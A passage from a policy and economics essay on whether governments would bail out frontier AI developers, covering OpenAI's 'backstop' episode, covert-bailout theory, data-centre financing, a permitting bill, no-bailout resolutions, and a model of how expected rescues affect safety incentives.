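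By the next day both executives had retreated. According to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was that American industrial strength needed both private companies and the government to play their part. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) also quotes his view that taxpayers should not rescue companies that "make bad business decisions or otherwise lose in the market". He said the only loan guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for American chip factories. He also explained that in the interview with Cowen he had been thinking of a catastrophe, such as a large cyberattack carried out with AI, not of a company that had built too many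 data centres.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed. This is a good reason not to rescue a company that fails through its own mistakes, because its customers can switch to competitors, as BP's could after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill. The argument is weaker if demand for AI falls short of expectations and all the developers run short of money together.

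### What OpenAI had asked for

Nine days before Friar spoke, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent the White House science office a list of requests. He wanted Congress to extend the 35 percent federal tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres, their servers and electricity grid equipment, which he said would "lower the effective cost of capital". He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, especially makers of transformers and other grid parts, because buyers of critical equipment often had to wait more than two years.

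Lehane therefore sought a tax credit for data centres but guarantees only for manufacturers, which is consistent with what Altman said in November. Altman's denial is harder to reconcile with Friar's "Exactly" and with a letter of March 2025 in which, according to Warren, OpenAI favoured tax credits, loans and other help for companies building AI infrastructure. Warren also noted that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not for the industry. OpenAI had promised to spend so much on computing that it would gain a great deal from any industry-wide programme.

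Warren had already written to Sacks on 18 November 2025, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. She claimed that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its investments in data centres. The Act is a Cold War law that lets the president finance industries important to national defence. Her claim goes further than Lehane's October text, which mentioned the Act in connection with manufacturers and raw materials. According to Warren, Sacks had not replied by late January.

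Lehane argued for public help mainly by citing competition from China, which by his figures added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He also cited an internal OpenAI estimate that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years. If much of that gain went to people other than the investors, private companies would build too little and a subsidy could be worthwhile. But the estimate comes from a company that would receive the subsidy, and investors were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars without it.

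A tax credit and a loan guarantee also affect risk-taking differently, even if they cost the government the same on average. If all of a $10 billion data centre qualified for the credit, its owner would receive $3.5 billion whether or not the business later did well. A guarantee costs the government nothing in a boom but a great deal in a bust, so the guarantee, unlike the credit, protects lenders from a bad loan.

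Friar and Lehane were discussing funding for construction, not help after a catastrophe. A guarantee of that kind would pay out if customers bought less AI than expected, even if no model ever hurt anyone. It would encourage companies to build too much, but would not directly make them careless about safety. Altman's remark to Cowen was about harm too large for private insurance to cover. If companies expected a rescue after such harm, they could have less incentive to prevent it.

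A loan guarantee can give the government a financial reason to rescue an AI company after a disaster, whatever the government intended when it signed the guarantee. A government that had guaranteed $100 billion of loans for data centres that OpenAI rents, for example, would have to pay if OpenAI collapsed for any reason, including a court award to victims.

### Cheryl Block's distinction

By late 2026 critics were accusing the government of helping AI companies in less obvious ways. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, based its accusation on a distinction that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

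Block (1992), in *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, defines a bailout as government help intended to keep a financially distressed business from failing. An overt bailout usually takes the form of direct aid, loans or loan guarantees. In 1979 Congress agreed to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of loans to the carmaker Chrysler. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion and repaid it years early, and the government made $311 million by selling rights to buy Chrysler shares. Block still calls it a bailout, because the government took a risk that commercial lenders had refused.

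A covert bailout gives a struggling company a tax break, relief from a regulation or protection from competitors. In 1981, for example, Congress gave steelmakers more time to meet clean-air standards because the industry was in distress. Chrysler gained $68.3 million over three years from a tax rule that in effect let loss-making companies sell deductions they couldn't use. Such help rarely appears in a budget as aid to a particular company, so voters may not notice it.

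Block's definition of a bailout excludes much government help. A bailout is for a company that will probably be unable to pay its bills in the near future, whereas an ordinary subsidy encourages something the government wants, such as hiring or research, and is often open to healthy companies too. The government must also intend to help the company, so an unintended benefit of some other policy doesn't count. Helping the company need not be the only motive, however. In 1970 Congress let struggling newspapers make agreements that competition law would otherwise have forbidden. It said that it wanted to preserve an independent press, but Block thinks that saving the newspapers was also part of the purpose.

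Lehane's tax credit would have been a subsidy by these tests. Friar's guarantee is harder to classify, because it had the form of an overt bailout but OpenAI could still raise money easily. Block suggests that the real bailout in the savings and loan crisis was arguably deposit insurance itself, which the government had set up half a century before it had to cover the losses. A guarantee on chip loans would have worked in the same way, since the government would have agreed to a rescue in good times and paid for it later if the loans went bad.

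Block's reasoning also applies to help after an accident. She argues that when the state pays a debt that a company would otherwise owe to its customers, it helps the company too. If an AI developer worth $200 billion did $500 billion of damage, the government would clearly be bailing it out by paying any of the first $200 billion. Paying only the remaining $300 billion, which the company could not cover, would be closer to disaster relief.

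### Shares for the government

In June 2026 the discussion turned to public ownership. President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, making them "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator from Vermont, had argued for something similar days earlier, and many of Trump's supporters had become hostile to the AI companies. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

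None of this was a bailout in Block's sense. Under Altman's idea, the government would not have put money into the companies. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $25 billion at its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. The public would get a share in the profits of an industry that may take over much of its work. For the companies, $25 billion might be a reasonable price for political goodwill.

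A stake might also serve as an insurance premium for the rescue that Altman thinks likely. Taxpayers would at least get something in good years, unlike the Japanese public, which began paying for TEPCO's rescue only after Fukushima. But shares are a poor way to pay an insurer, because any that a fund still held would be nearly worthless when OpenAI needed saving. The government would have money to spend if the fund sold its shares in time, or if OpenAI paid an annual cash fee instead.

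Public ownership could also make a rescue more likely. A 5 percent stake would not by itself justify spending $100 billion, but a president who had called the companies partners might find it harder to abandon them. The government might also regulate them more leniently, since strict safety rules or large damages could reduce the value of its shares. Japan has had this problem since it took control of TEPCO and came to depend on selling the shares at a profit.

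### Bonds backed by data centres

In August 2026 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, made it easier to sell bonds backed by data centres. Through securitisation, a company raises money by selling bonds that are repaid from a steady income, such as the rent on a group of data centres. Before 2008 many mortgage lenders sold nearly every loan they made, so they had little reason to care whether the borrowers would repay. The Dodd-Frank Act therefore normally requires whoever arranges a securitisation to keep at least 5 percent of the risk.

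SEC staff agreed that this rule does not apply to data-centre deals, although their letter has no legal force, according to Stan's *Data centre securitisation* (2026). The sponsor of a $1 billion deal might no longer need to keep $50 million at stake. Bloomberg's *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026) reports that the relief covers a large share of these deals, but not all, and frees them from some disclosures that similar bonds require. The relief came as Nvidia and several Wall Street firms announced a $500 billion plan to finance AI, according to Almazora's *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds* (2026).

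Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer count the letter as one of the government's gifts to the AI industry. Block does list relief from regulation among his covert methods, but the borrowers were not in distress in August, and investors were eager to lend to them. The staff's stated position also concerned which deals the rule covers, not who needed help. Anyone who thinks data centres are sound investments would see nothing wrong with making them cheaper to finance.

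The letter does nothing to protect bond buyers, and it leaves them with less information and a sponsor that has less to lose. Its effect on future rescues is indirect. If pension funds and insurers end up holding the bonds, a crash will hurt many people who never chose to invest in AI, and a future government will find it harder to refuse help.

### The permitting bill

The accusation of a covert bailout is aimed mainly at the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November 2026, according to the critical newsletter *The AI Land Grab Behind America’s “Affordability” Bill* (Maloney, 2026). At the end of November it was awaiting a House vote.

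BAAJA would make it easier to get permits for many kinds of construction, including power lines, pipelines and public transport. Johnson (2026), another critic, says in *Permitting the AI Bubble* that the bill would speed up environmental reviews, restrict the water-quality certificates that states can demand, and charge the cost of new power lines to the customers who benefit. Johnson compares these provisions with a letter from groups that lobby for faster permits, and finds that the bill meets all of their main demands. Lehane had asked for much the same in October 2025 and endorsed an earlier House bill on environmental reviews.

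Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer concede that BAAJA contains no promise of taxpayers' money. They argue that it would shelter AI companies from market discipline by writing the industry's energy policies into law while investors were abandoning AI shares and before a new Democratic majority arrived in January. They see it as part of a pattern that includes government contracts, the SEC letter and the White House's November proposal on cybersecurity liability. They say that proposal would protect AI developers from damages, although news reports suggested that it concerned penalties from regulators, not victims' lawsuits.

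Supporters of the bill say faster permits would lower the cost of building, and therefore of electricity, and let developers connect more clean energy to the grid. *The Left is Misrepresenting the Permitting Reform Bill* (Lowman, 2026) calls BAAJA a monumental bill for affordability and the climate, and calls the attacks on it misguided. Some supporters claim that it would not help data centres at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects this claim, but also denies that the bill is purely a gift to the industry. It reports that supporters have also argued that BAAJA would force data centres to protect households from higher electricity bills.

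The bill's opponents have a political reason to present it as being about AI. Heatmap News found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 percent a year before. According to a leaked transcript the site cites, opponents planned to link the bill to data centres within hours of its release.

BAAJA fits Block's definition poorly. Senator Joe Manchin proposed a broadly similar permitting bill in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the idea cannot have started as a way to save AI companies. Some senators may have voted for BAAJA partly because AI shares were falling, which would make it a mixed case like the newspaper law. But most of its beneficiaries, such as wind farms and gas pipelines, were not failing.

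The bill would also be poorly suited to rescuing a company that had run out of cash. A faster permit lets a developer build sooner, which saves money if customers are waiting but otherwise wastes more of it. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue more persuasively that favours can add up. An industry that keeps getting its way may reasonably expect help in a crisis. But if every law that benefits AI companies counts as a covert bailout, the term no longer distinguishes a rescue from a law won through ordinary lobbying.

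### Promising not to rescue anyone

Some Democrats want Congress to rule out a bailout before anyone needs one. On 28 October 2026 Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California unveiled a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies, or financial firms that had lent to or invested in them. It opposes using tools from the 2008 crisis, including Federal Reserve emergency loans, debt guarantees and capital injections. AI companies would instead go through ordinary bankruptcy. Executives who had taken excessive risks or broken the law would have to give up their gains and anything bought with those gains, including yachts and survival bunkers. The title also rules out "exceptional regulatory support", so Casar seems to have had covert bailouts in mind as well.

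The resolution only states an opinion and would not change existing law, according to Luckey's *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (2026). Casar hoped for a vote early in 2027 if his party won the House. Senator Adam Schiff of California planned his own resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), citing the news site Semafor. Outside Congress, Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, Sherer wanted policymakers to prepare now to resist the industry's demands.

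Block herself told Martin (2012), in *Financial regulatory systems fragmented and unprepared for next crisis, says bailout expert*, that political pledges of no more bailouts "simply are not credible", even when Congress writes them into law. A nonbinding resolution is weaker than such a law. In *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block adds that indirect bailouts would probably continue even if Congress ended overt ones.

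Casar's preamble shows why the promise would be hard to keep. It says that ten or fewer giant AI-related companies are together worth more than $27 trillion, over 80 percent of annual GDP, and that a collapse might do at least as much harm as the 2008 crisis. The more convincing this is, the less reason investors have to believe that Congress would let the companies fail. Similarly, people in Kydland and Prescott's example build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect their houses once they are built.

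Casar and Waters also want to make bailouts easier to refuse by having Congress help households directly, create jobs and protect retirement savings. If people who lost their jobs or pensions in a crash could count on that help, politicians would be under less pressure to save the companies for their sake. A recorded vote might also make some members of Congress hesitate to support a rescue later. These measures probably won't convince a bondholder who thinks the whole financial system is at risk that the government would refuse a bailout, but they could matter if only a single company were in trouble.

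The resolution is mainly about a financial crash. Read literally, it also opposes rescuing a developer that became insolvent because its model injured people. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the victims would have to share the company's remaining assets with its lenders and suppliers. A government that felt obliged to pay the victims could do so without saving the company, as long as someone had worked out how before the disaster.

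### Who has lent to the AI industry

Whether investors expect a rescue matters most where AI companies rely on borrowed money. OpenAI has raised much of its money by selling shares, but it has promised to buy computing from companies that borrow to build it. Warren's letter describes OpenAI's position at the start of 2026. The company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, and it did not expect a profit until 2030. Partners such as Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave had borrowed almost $100 billion to build for OpenAI, which had comparatively little debt itself.

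Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it, as payment for chips and computing. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, and OpenAI agreed to buy Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's sales disappointed, Nvidia could lose both a customer and much of its investment. Anthropic made a similar deal in November 2025. It promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic.

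Warren estimates that OpenAI's revenue could fall $300 billion short of its commitments. The calculation assumes revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the following five years, or $1.1 trillion in total. It leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027 and any growth after annual sales reach $200 billion, which would shrink the gap. But it also assumes that OpenAI can spend all its revenue on computing, which makes the gap look too small. The gap could easily be much larger or disappear, depending on how fast sales grow.

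These commitments aren't debts to bondholders. If a developer stopped paying, the data-centre owner would lose its tenant and might struggle to repay its lenders. It could look for another tenant, but would have to accept a much lower rent if demand for AI had dropped everywhere. So an AI developer with few bonds of its own could still cause large losses for banks, insurers and pension funds, much as a failure of Continental Illinois would have hurt the small banks that kept money there.

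The Bank of England similarly warned in its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 that AI companies were relying more on debt, and that losses on this lending could threaten financial stability if share prices fell sharply. This risk explains why a government might feel forced to step in, but it doesn't show that lenders expect the government to do so.

### Do lenders count on a rescue?

If investors expected a rescue, the effect would probably appear first in the bonds of OpenAI's partners, which have done much of the borrowing. Under the IMF's formula, lenders who saw a 25% chance that the government would repay them in full would accept a spread 25% lower.

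But a low spread might equally mean that investors expect AI to do well enough that a default is unlikely. Economists can check banks' spreads against decades of bank failures. Large data-centre companies that depend on one or two AI developers have existed for only a few years, so economists largely have to guess how likely they are to default.

The other methods that economists use for banks are also hard to apply here. Economists can compare a bank's credit ratings with and without outside support, but ordinary companies usually don't have both ratings. Nor is there a good comparison group of similar companies that the government would certainly let fail. The largest cloud companies are a poor test because Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are so profitable that they could borrow cheaply even if everyone knew the government would never help them.

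The events of November 2025 are hard to use as a natural experiment. Friar's remark should have raised hopes of a guarantee and Sacks's refusal should have lowered them, but the two came only a day apart, and Friar had begun to retreat from her remark in between. It would be hard to tell whether any movement in bond prices reflected changing hopes of a guarantee, ordinary news about AI, or the discovery that OpenAI's finance chief thought the industry might want public help.

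The fall in AI shares in November 2026 is not much better evidence. It suggests that shareholders did not feel fully protected, but a rescue may protect only lenders, as at Continental Illinois. Acharya and colleagues' findings on companies outside finance are a reason not to assume that lenders treat AI companies like big banks just because they are large.

Statements like Altman's show that industry leaders take the possibility of government help seriously, and the financing figures show who would ask for it. Neither establishes that lenders already charge less interest because they expect that help. A bad year would provide better evidence. If the bonds of a heavily indebted data-centre company held their value while its main customer was running out of cash, lenders would probably be expecting a rescue, though perhaps from Microsoft or Nvidia rather than the Treasury.

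## Does an expected rescue already cap what AI developers would lose?

Congress set the nuclear liability cap in dollars. The limit that an expected rescue places on an owner's losses isn't written down anywhere, but a simple model makes the two comparable. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

### The equivalent cap

Suppose a developer worth *A* causes an accident that does *H* of harm, and *H* is larger than *A*. Without protection, the owners lose *A*, the whole company. Under a legal cap *C* smaller than *A*, they lose *C*. If the government rescues the company with probability *q* and leaves the owners a share *k* of what they had, they expect to lose

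(1 − *q* × *k*) × *A*.

A legal cap of this size would cost the owners the same on average, so it is the rescue's equivalent cap. (In the IMF's formula for credit spreads, *q* meant something else, the chance that a bank gets into trouble.)

Suppose the developer worth $200 billion does $500 billion of damage and has a 50 percent chance of a rescue that lets its owners keep 40 percent of their wealth. The owners lose $200 billion without a rescue and $120 billion with one, so their expected loss is $160 billion, the same as under a $160 billion liability cap. For comparison, assume a legal cap of $16 billion, roughly what the whole American nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident.

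Suppose also that the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening over the next year, and that the developer can reduce that chance to 0.5 percent by spending $0.9 billion on a precaution such as longer testing. The precaution is worth half a percent of the loss to whoever would bear that loss.

| | Loss in an accident | Value of the precaution | Worth $0.9 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
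| Unprotected owners | $200 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Owners who expect the rescue | $160 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| Owners under the legal cap | $16 billion | $0.08 billion | No |

The expected rescue changes the decision only because the precaution's price falls between $0.8 billion and $1 billion. If the precaution cost $0.5 billion, owners who expected a rescue would still buy it, while owners under the cap would not. If it cost $2 billion, no owners would buy it, although society would gain from it. In this example, most of the gap between the precaution's value to society and its value to owners comes from limited liability, which accounts for $1.5 billion, while the expected rescue adds only $0.2 billion.

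A rescue would protect the owners as much as the $16 billion cap only if *q* × *k* were 0.92, so even if the rescue were certain, they would have to keep 92 percent of their wealth. Few rescues have left shareholders with that much. Continental Illinois's shareholders lost almost everything, and TEPCO's lost more than 90 percent within three months. If the rescue is certain but the owners keep only 10 percent (*k* = 0.1), the equivalent cap is $180 billion, and the precaution is worth exactly what it costs.

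After the September 11 attacks, Congress retroactively capped US airlines' liability at the amount of their insurance. An AI developer could hope for the same treatment if terrorists used its model in an attack, since it could present itself as a fellow victim. The most it would lose might therefore be much lower for misuse than for an accident its model caused alone.

### When the shareholders get nothing

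If a rescue wipes out the shareholders, *k* is zero and the owners lose *A* whether or not the government steps in. But the prospect of a rescue can still benefit them through their lenders.

Suppose the developer also owes $50 billion, and its lenders would lose all of it after the accident unless the government repaid them. With a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, the lenders need an extra $500 million a year in interest to break even. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that the government would repay them, they need only $250 million, and the owners keep the other $250 million in every year without an accident.

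An expected rescue also reduces the developer's reward for being careful. If lenders saw the developer halve its accident risk, they could charge $250 million less without a rescue, but only $125 million less with one. Lenders may find it hard to judge how well a developer tests its models, so the reward might be small even without a rescue.

Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that OpenAI gains more from the prospect of a bailout than it would from an actual one. The prospect would reassure investors who fear a bubble, but a company that had needed public money might never regain their trust. If so, an implicit guarantee could be valuable to a developer even if the government never has to honour it. Leicht also thinks OpenAI's talk of a "backstop" weakened the guarantee, because it provoked the White House into ruling out a bailout.

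### Trout's two conditions

Trout's 2025 article sets two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI. The risks must be large enough to force an emergency government response, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would be willing, or obliged, to prop it up.

Trout considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the disasters that experts fear, such as a criminal using a model to make a biological weapon or AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. Trout thinks the second is increasingly likely to hold, because administrations of both parties now treat AI as critical.

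The first condition alone is weak evidence that a government would rescue a developer. The *Deepwater Horizon* spill also forced an emergency response, but the government billed BP for it. The second condition is more important, but it concerns the industry as a whole, and a government can believe that the country needs AI without believing that it needs any particular developer.

Trout also points out that the government can help companies that are far from insolvent. Suppose the developer belongs to a company worth $3 trillion that would have to pay the whole $500 billion. The precaution is then worth the full $2.5 billion to the company's owners, as it is to society. If the government spends $100 billion on containing the damage and helping the victims, and never asks for the money back, the owners bear only $400 billion and the precaution is worth $2 billion to them. This aid would not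 usually be called a bailout, but in dollars it weakens the owners' incentive more than the rescue in the first example did.

A regulatory backlash would make a rescue less likely, and Trout's main example of such a backlash is the nuclear industry. The Three Mile Island accident hurt American operators' profits and slowed construction, and after Fukushima nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for years.

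But Japan also rescued TEPCO. The government could shut down the industry's reactors and still keep the company alive, because Tokyo needed electricity more than nuclear power. If a backlash against AI also mainly affected the terms of a rescue, it would lower *k* more than *q*. The backlash would also hurt competitors that had nothing to do with the accident, giving developers a reason to watch each other.

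### How quickly a developer could fail

Zhang's *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?* quotes a definition by Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. A company is too big to fail if its unexpected liquidation would badly hurt the rest of the financial system and the economy because of its size, complexity, connections and critical functions. Large AI developers may come to fit most of this definition, but they are less likely than banks to fail unexpectedly.

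Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew or tried to withdraw about $142 billion in two days, but Anthropic's shareholders cannot withdraw their money and can only sell their shares to someone else. Its convertible notes, a form of debt, had in effect already turned into shares.

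However, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. These payments fall due over years, so a developer that could no longer afford them would miss one instalment at a time, and American bankruptcy law would let it abandon the remaining leases. The owners of the data centres and their lenders would then bear much of the loss.

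A developer that spends more than it earns can still fail quickly if investors stop buying its shares. Trout thought in 2025 that OpenAI might cover a sudden $20 billion bill by raising more money, but could also soon go bankrupt if its backers rushed to get out. Business customers can also leave within weeks. Even so, the government would probably have months rather than a weekend to plan a resolution, as Japan did with TEPCO.

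### How the losses could spread

Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) describes OpenAI as so central to the AI economy that its troubles could put other companies and investors at significant risk. Leicht attributes this to OpenAI's deals with chip companies, large American corporations and foreign governments, each of which now has a reason to want it to survive. They might also ask the government to save it.

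An accident could also spread losses across companies in a way that has no close parallel in banking. If several developers train their models by similar methods, regulators might reasonably stop all of them until somebody knows what went wrong. Careful companies would then lose income along with the careless one. Trout makes a similar point about reputation, which competitors in a young industry largely share.

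A government has more control over this kind of contagion than over a bank run. It can let a developer's models back into use after an inspection, but it can't order depositors to trust their bank. For now, a shutdown would also do less immediate harm than a banking panic. Most companies could manage for a few weeks without their AI model, but not without the bank account they pay their staff from. This difference will shrink if businesses let AI agents run more of their operations.

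### Rivals and rich parents

Governments find it easier to let a company fail if its customers have somewhere else to go. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that frontier models are basically commodities, because the best ones behave much alike and competitors only a few months behind give theirs away. The leaders also change places. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June 2026, but its lead looked fragile, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion to build up its AI business.

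Rivals might not have enough computing capacity to take on all of OpenAI's customers at once. But if OpenAI failed, the data centres it rents would need new tenants. The shortage could end once a competitor took over the leases and installed its own models. It would last longer if the accident had made regulators suspicious of every similar model.

Some developers also have an owner that could pay. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 and very large profits. A $20 billion bill would be unpleasant but would not come close to bankrupting them. They could also afford to close a failed AI business without government help.

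A rich owner helps the victims only if it has to pay, however. A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, so it matters a lot which company develops and sells the model. Limited liability also protects an individual shareholder's personal wealth. Trout cites Elon Musk's fortune, then about $374 billion, as a reason to think xAI less judgment-proof than other start-ups, but although Musk might have chosen to save xAI, its victims could not have forced him to. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has more to lose than xAI did alone but could rely on the same protection if it kept xAI as a separate subsidiary.

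### What the military needs

Leicht compares OpenAI with two earlier American bailouts. The government rescued carmakers in 2008 and 2009 largely to save jobs, many of them in Michigan, a swing state in presidential elections. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, which is not a swing state. In 1971 Congress saved the aircraft maker Lockheed because the armed forces depended on it. Lockheed is the better precedent for AI, and a frontier developer might try to argue that the armed forces depend on it too.

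The dispute between Anthropic and the government tested how strong that case is for a single company. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. "We don't need it," Trump wrote in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers and would no longer depend on one company.

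The department had a reason to make the switch sound easy, and the remaining third may be the hardest part. Even so, a customer that can replace most of a supplier's work in about four months has little need to rescue that supplier. The armed forces appear to need frontier AI, but they can get it from several companies.

The dispute also suggests that *q* could vary between developers for reasons unrelated to how safe they are. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors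 its views on safety could make it a political target. If only a president's friends can expect a rescue, the guarantee rewards political loyalty, and a developer could improve its chances of rescue without making its models any safer.

Leicht sees a further weakness in the strategic argument. If the industry needed saving because its sales had disappointed, people would ask why something so important had so few paying customers. This is a good point about a financial crash, but a disaster caused by AI could strengthen the strategic argument. If a model shut down a national power grid, that would prove its military value. The government would then badly want to keep the model and its builders out of foreign hands, but it could do so without saving the shareholders.

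### What bankruptcy leaves behind

When a bank fails, its knowledge of its borrowers is lost, but more of an AI developer's business could survive. Leicht points out that much of the money tied up in the AI boom consists of promises to pay for data centres and chips that don't exist yet. Existing data centres and staff could switch to other work, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert. Leicht accepts that the assets would lose much of their market value, but the loss would fall mainly on large investors, and the country would still have the buildings and chips.

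The model itself is even easier to preserve. A new owner could run the same files on the same computers, and most customers might notice only a different name on the bill. But Schneier says frontier models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. A buyer who wanted to stay at the frontier would also need the researchers, who can resign. If the model had caused the disaster, running it might be prohibited.

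Schneier proposes that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail financially and turn them into national laboratories. In the model, this is a rescue with *k* close to zero, in which the country keeps the technology and investors bear the losses.

The government might also take over a developer while it was still healthy. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the American constitution lets the government seize almost any property if it pays "just compensation". In the simplest case, if a company had 100 million shares with a market price of $2 each, the government would buy them all and control the company for $200 million. Porcaro suggests the government might get Anthropic for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hoped to sell its shares.

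The more important AI becomes, the more reason the government has to want control of it, and it may pay shareholders less than they would like. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, that investing in AI developers is safe because the technology is too important for the government to let them fail. Seizing a developer at a low price would take money from owners who had harmed nobody, which is the opposite of guaranteeing their investment.

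### One company or the whole industry

The case for a rescue is stronger if all the developers get into trouble at the same time. Customers would have no rival to turn to, and the data centres would have no new tenants. Leicht doubts that the government could in practice save "AI" while letting OpenAI fail. OpenAI's failure might bring down the other developers, because so many companies have tied themselves to it and so many people think of it as the whole industry.

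Suppose one developer's accident has a 30 percent chance of endangering the whole industry, and the government would rescue the industry 80 percent of the time but a single company only 10 percent of the time. The developer's overall chance of a rescue is then 31 percent. If the owners would again keep 40 percent of their wealth, the equivalent cap is about $175 billion.

But a government that rescues an industry can exclude the company that caused the disaster. It could lend to the other developers and buy their services while the guilty one went through bankruptcy. Politicians might find this attractive, because the competitors would be victims of someone else's carelessness. In the example, the guilty developer's chance of a rescue drops to 7 percent and its equivalent cap rises to $194 billion, so the expected rescue hardly protects its owners.

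This option depends on the government being able to tell who was to blame, which would be much harder after a financial crash, when every developer had borrowed and built too much. Companies that expect help only if they all fail together also have a reason to take the same risks as their competitors, a problem banking economists call "too many to fail". An AI developer that built far more data centres than its rivals might go bankrupt alone, but if they all built too many, each could hope to share in a rescue.

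Political opposition makes a rescue less likely in every case, though the effect is probably largest when only one company needs saving. Leicht notes that AI is unpopular enough for ambitious politicians in both parties to campaign against it.

### Competition for market share

An expected rescue makes little difference if developers hardly think about liability. Trout argues that competition distorts their decisions more than being judgment-proof does. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. Those valuations made sense only if the winners could expect an enormous market. Several of the industry's leaders also say that whoever builds the most advanced AI first may decide humanity's future, and people who believe this will not want to come second.

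In the model, competition could easily outweigh liability. A precaution that cuts the chance of losing the whole company by half a percentage point is worth 0.5 percent of the company's value to its owners, whatever the company's size, or 0.4 percent with the expected rescue. If the precaution delays a product and the lost customers reduce the company's value by 1 percent, the owners will reject it whether or not they expect a rescue.

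Changes of that size are common. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, more slowly than before, and Mowshowitz reports that the company's value in prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news. That drop is eight times what the precaution would be worth to unprotected owners and 40 times the difference the expected rescue makes.

Competition encourages some kinds of safety work, even if it discourages others. Trout points out that developers have a good commercial reason to stop their models from making things up, because doing so would win customers. Preventing a rare catastrophe is harder to sell, because customers can't easily tell which model is less likely to help build a weapon, and may not care if the victims would be strangers.

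As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites news reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence makes underinvestment in safety plausible, but it doesn't show that competition is the main cause, because weak liability would have much the same effect. To separate the two, researchers would need to see what developers did when competition changed and liability didn't, or the reverse.

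In its IPO filing, Anthropic acknowledged that delaying or withholding a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A company selling shares has legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how often Anthropic actually delays or withholds a model for safety reasons.

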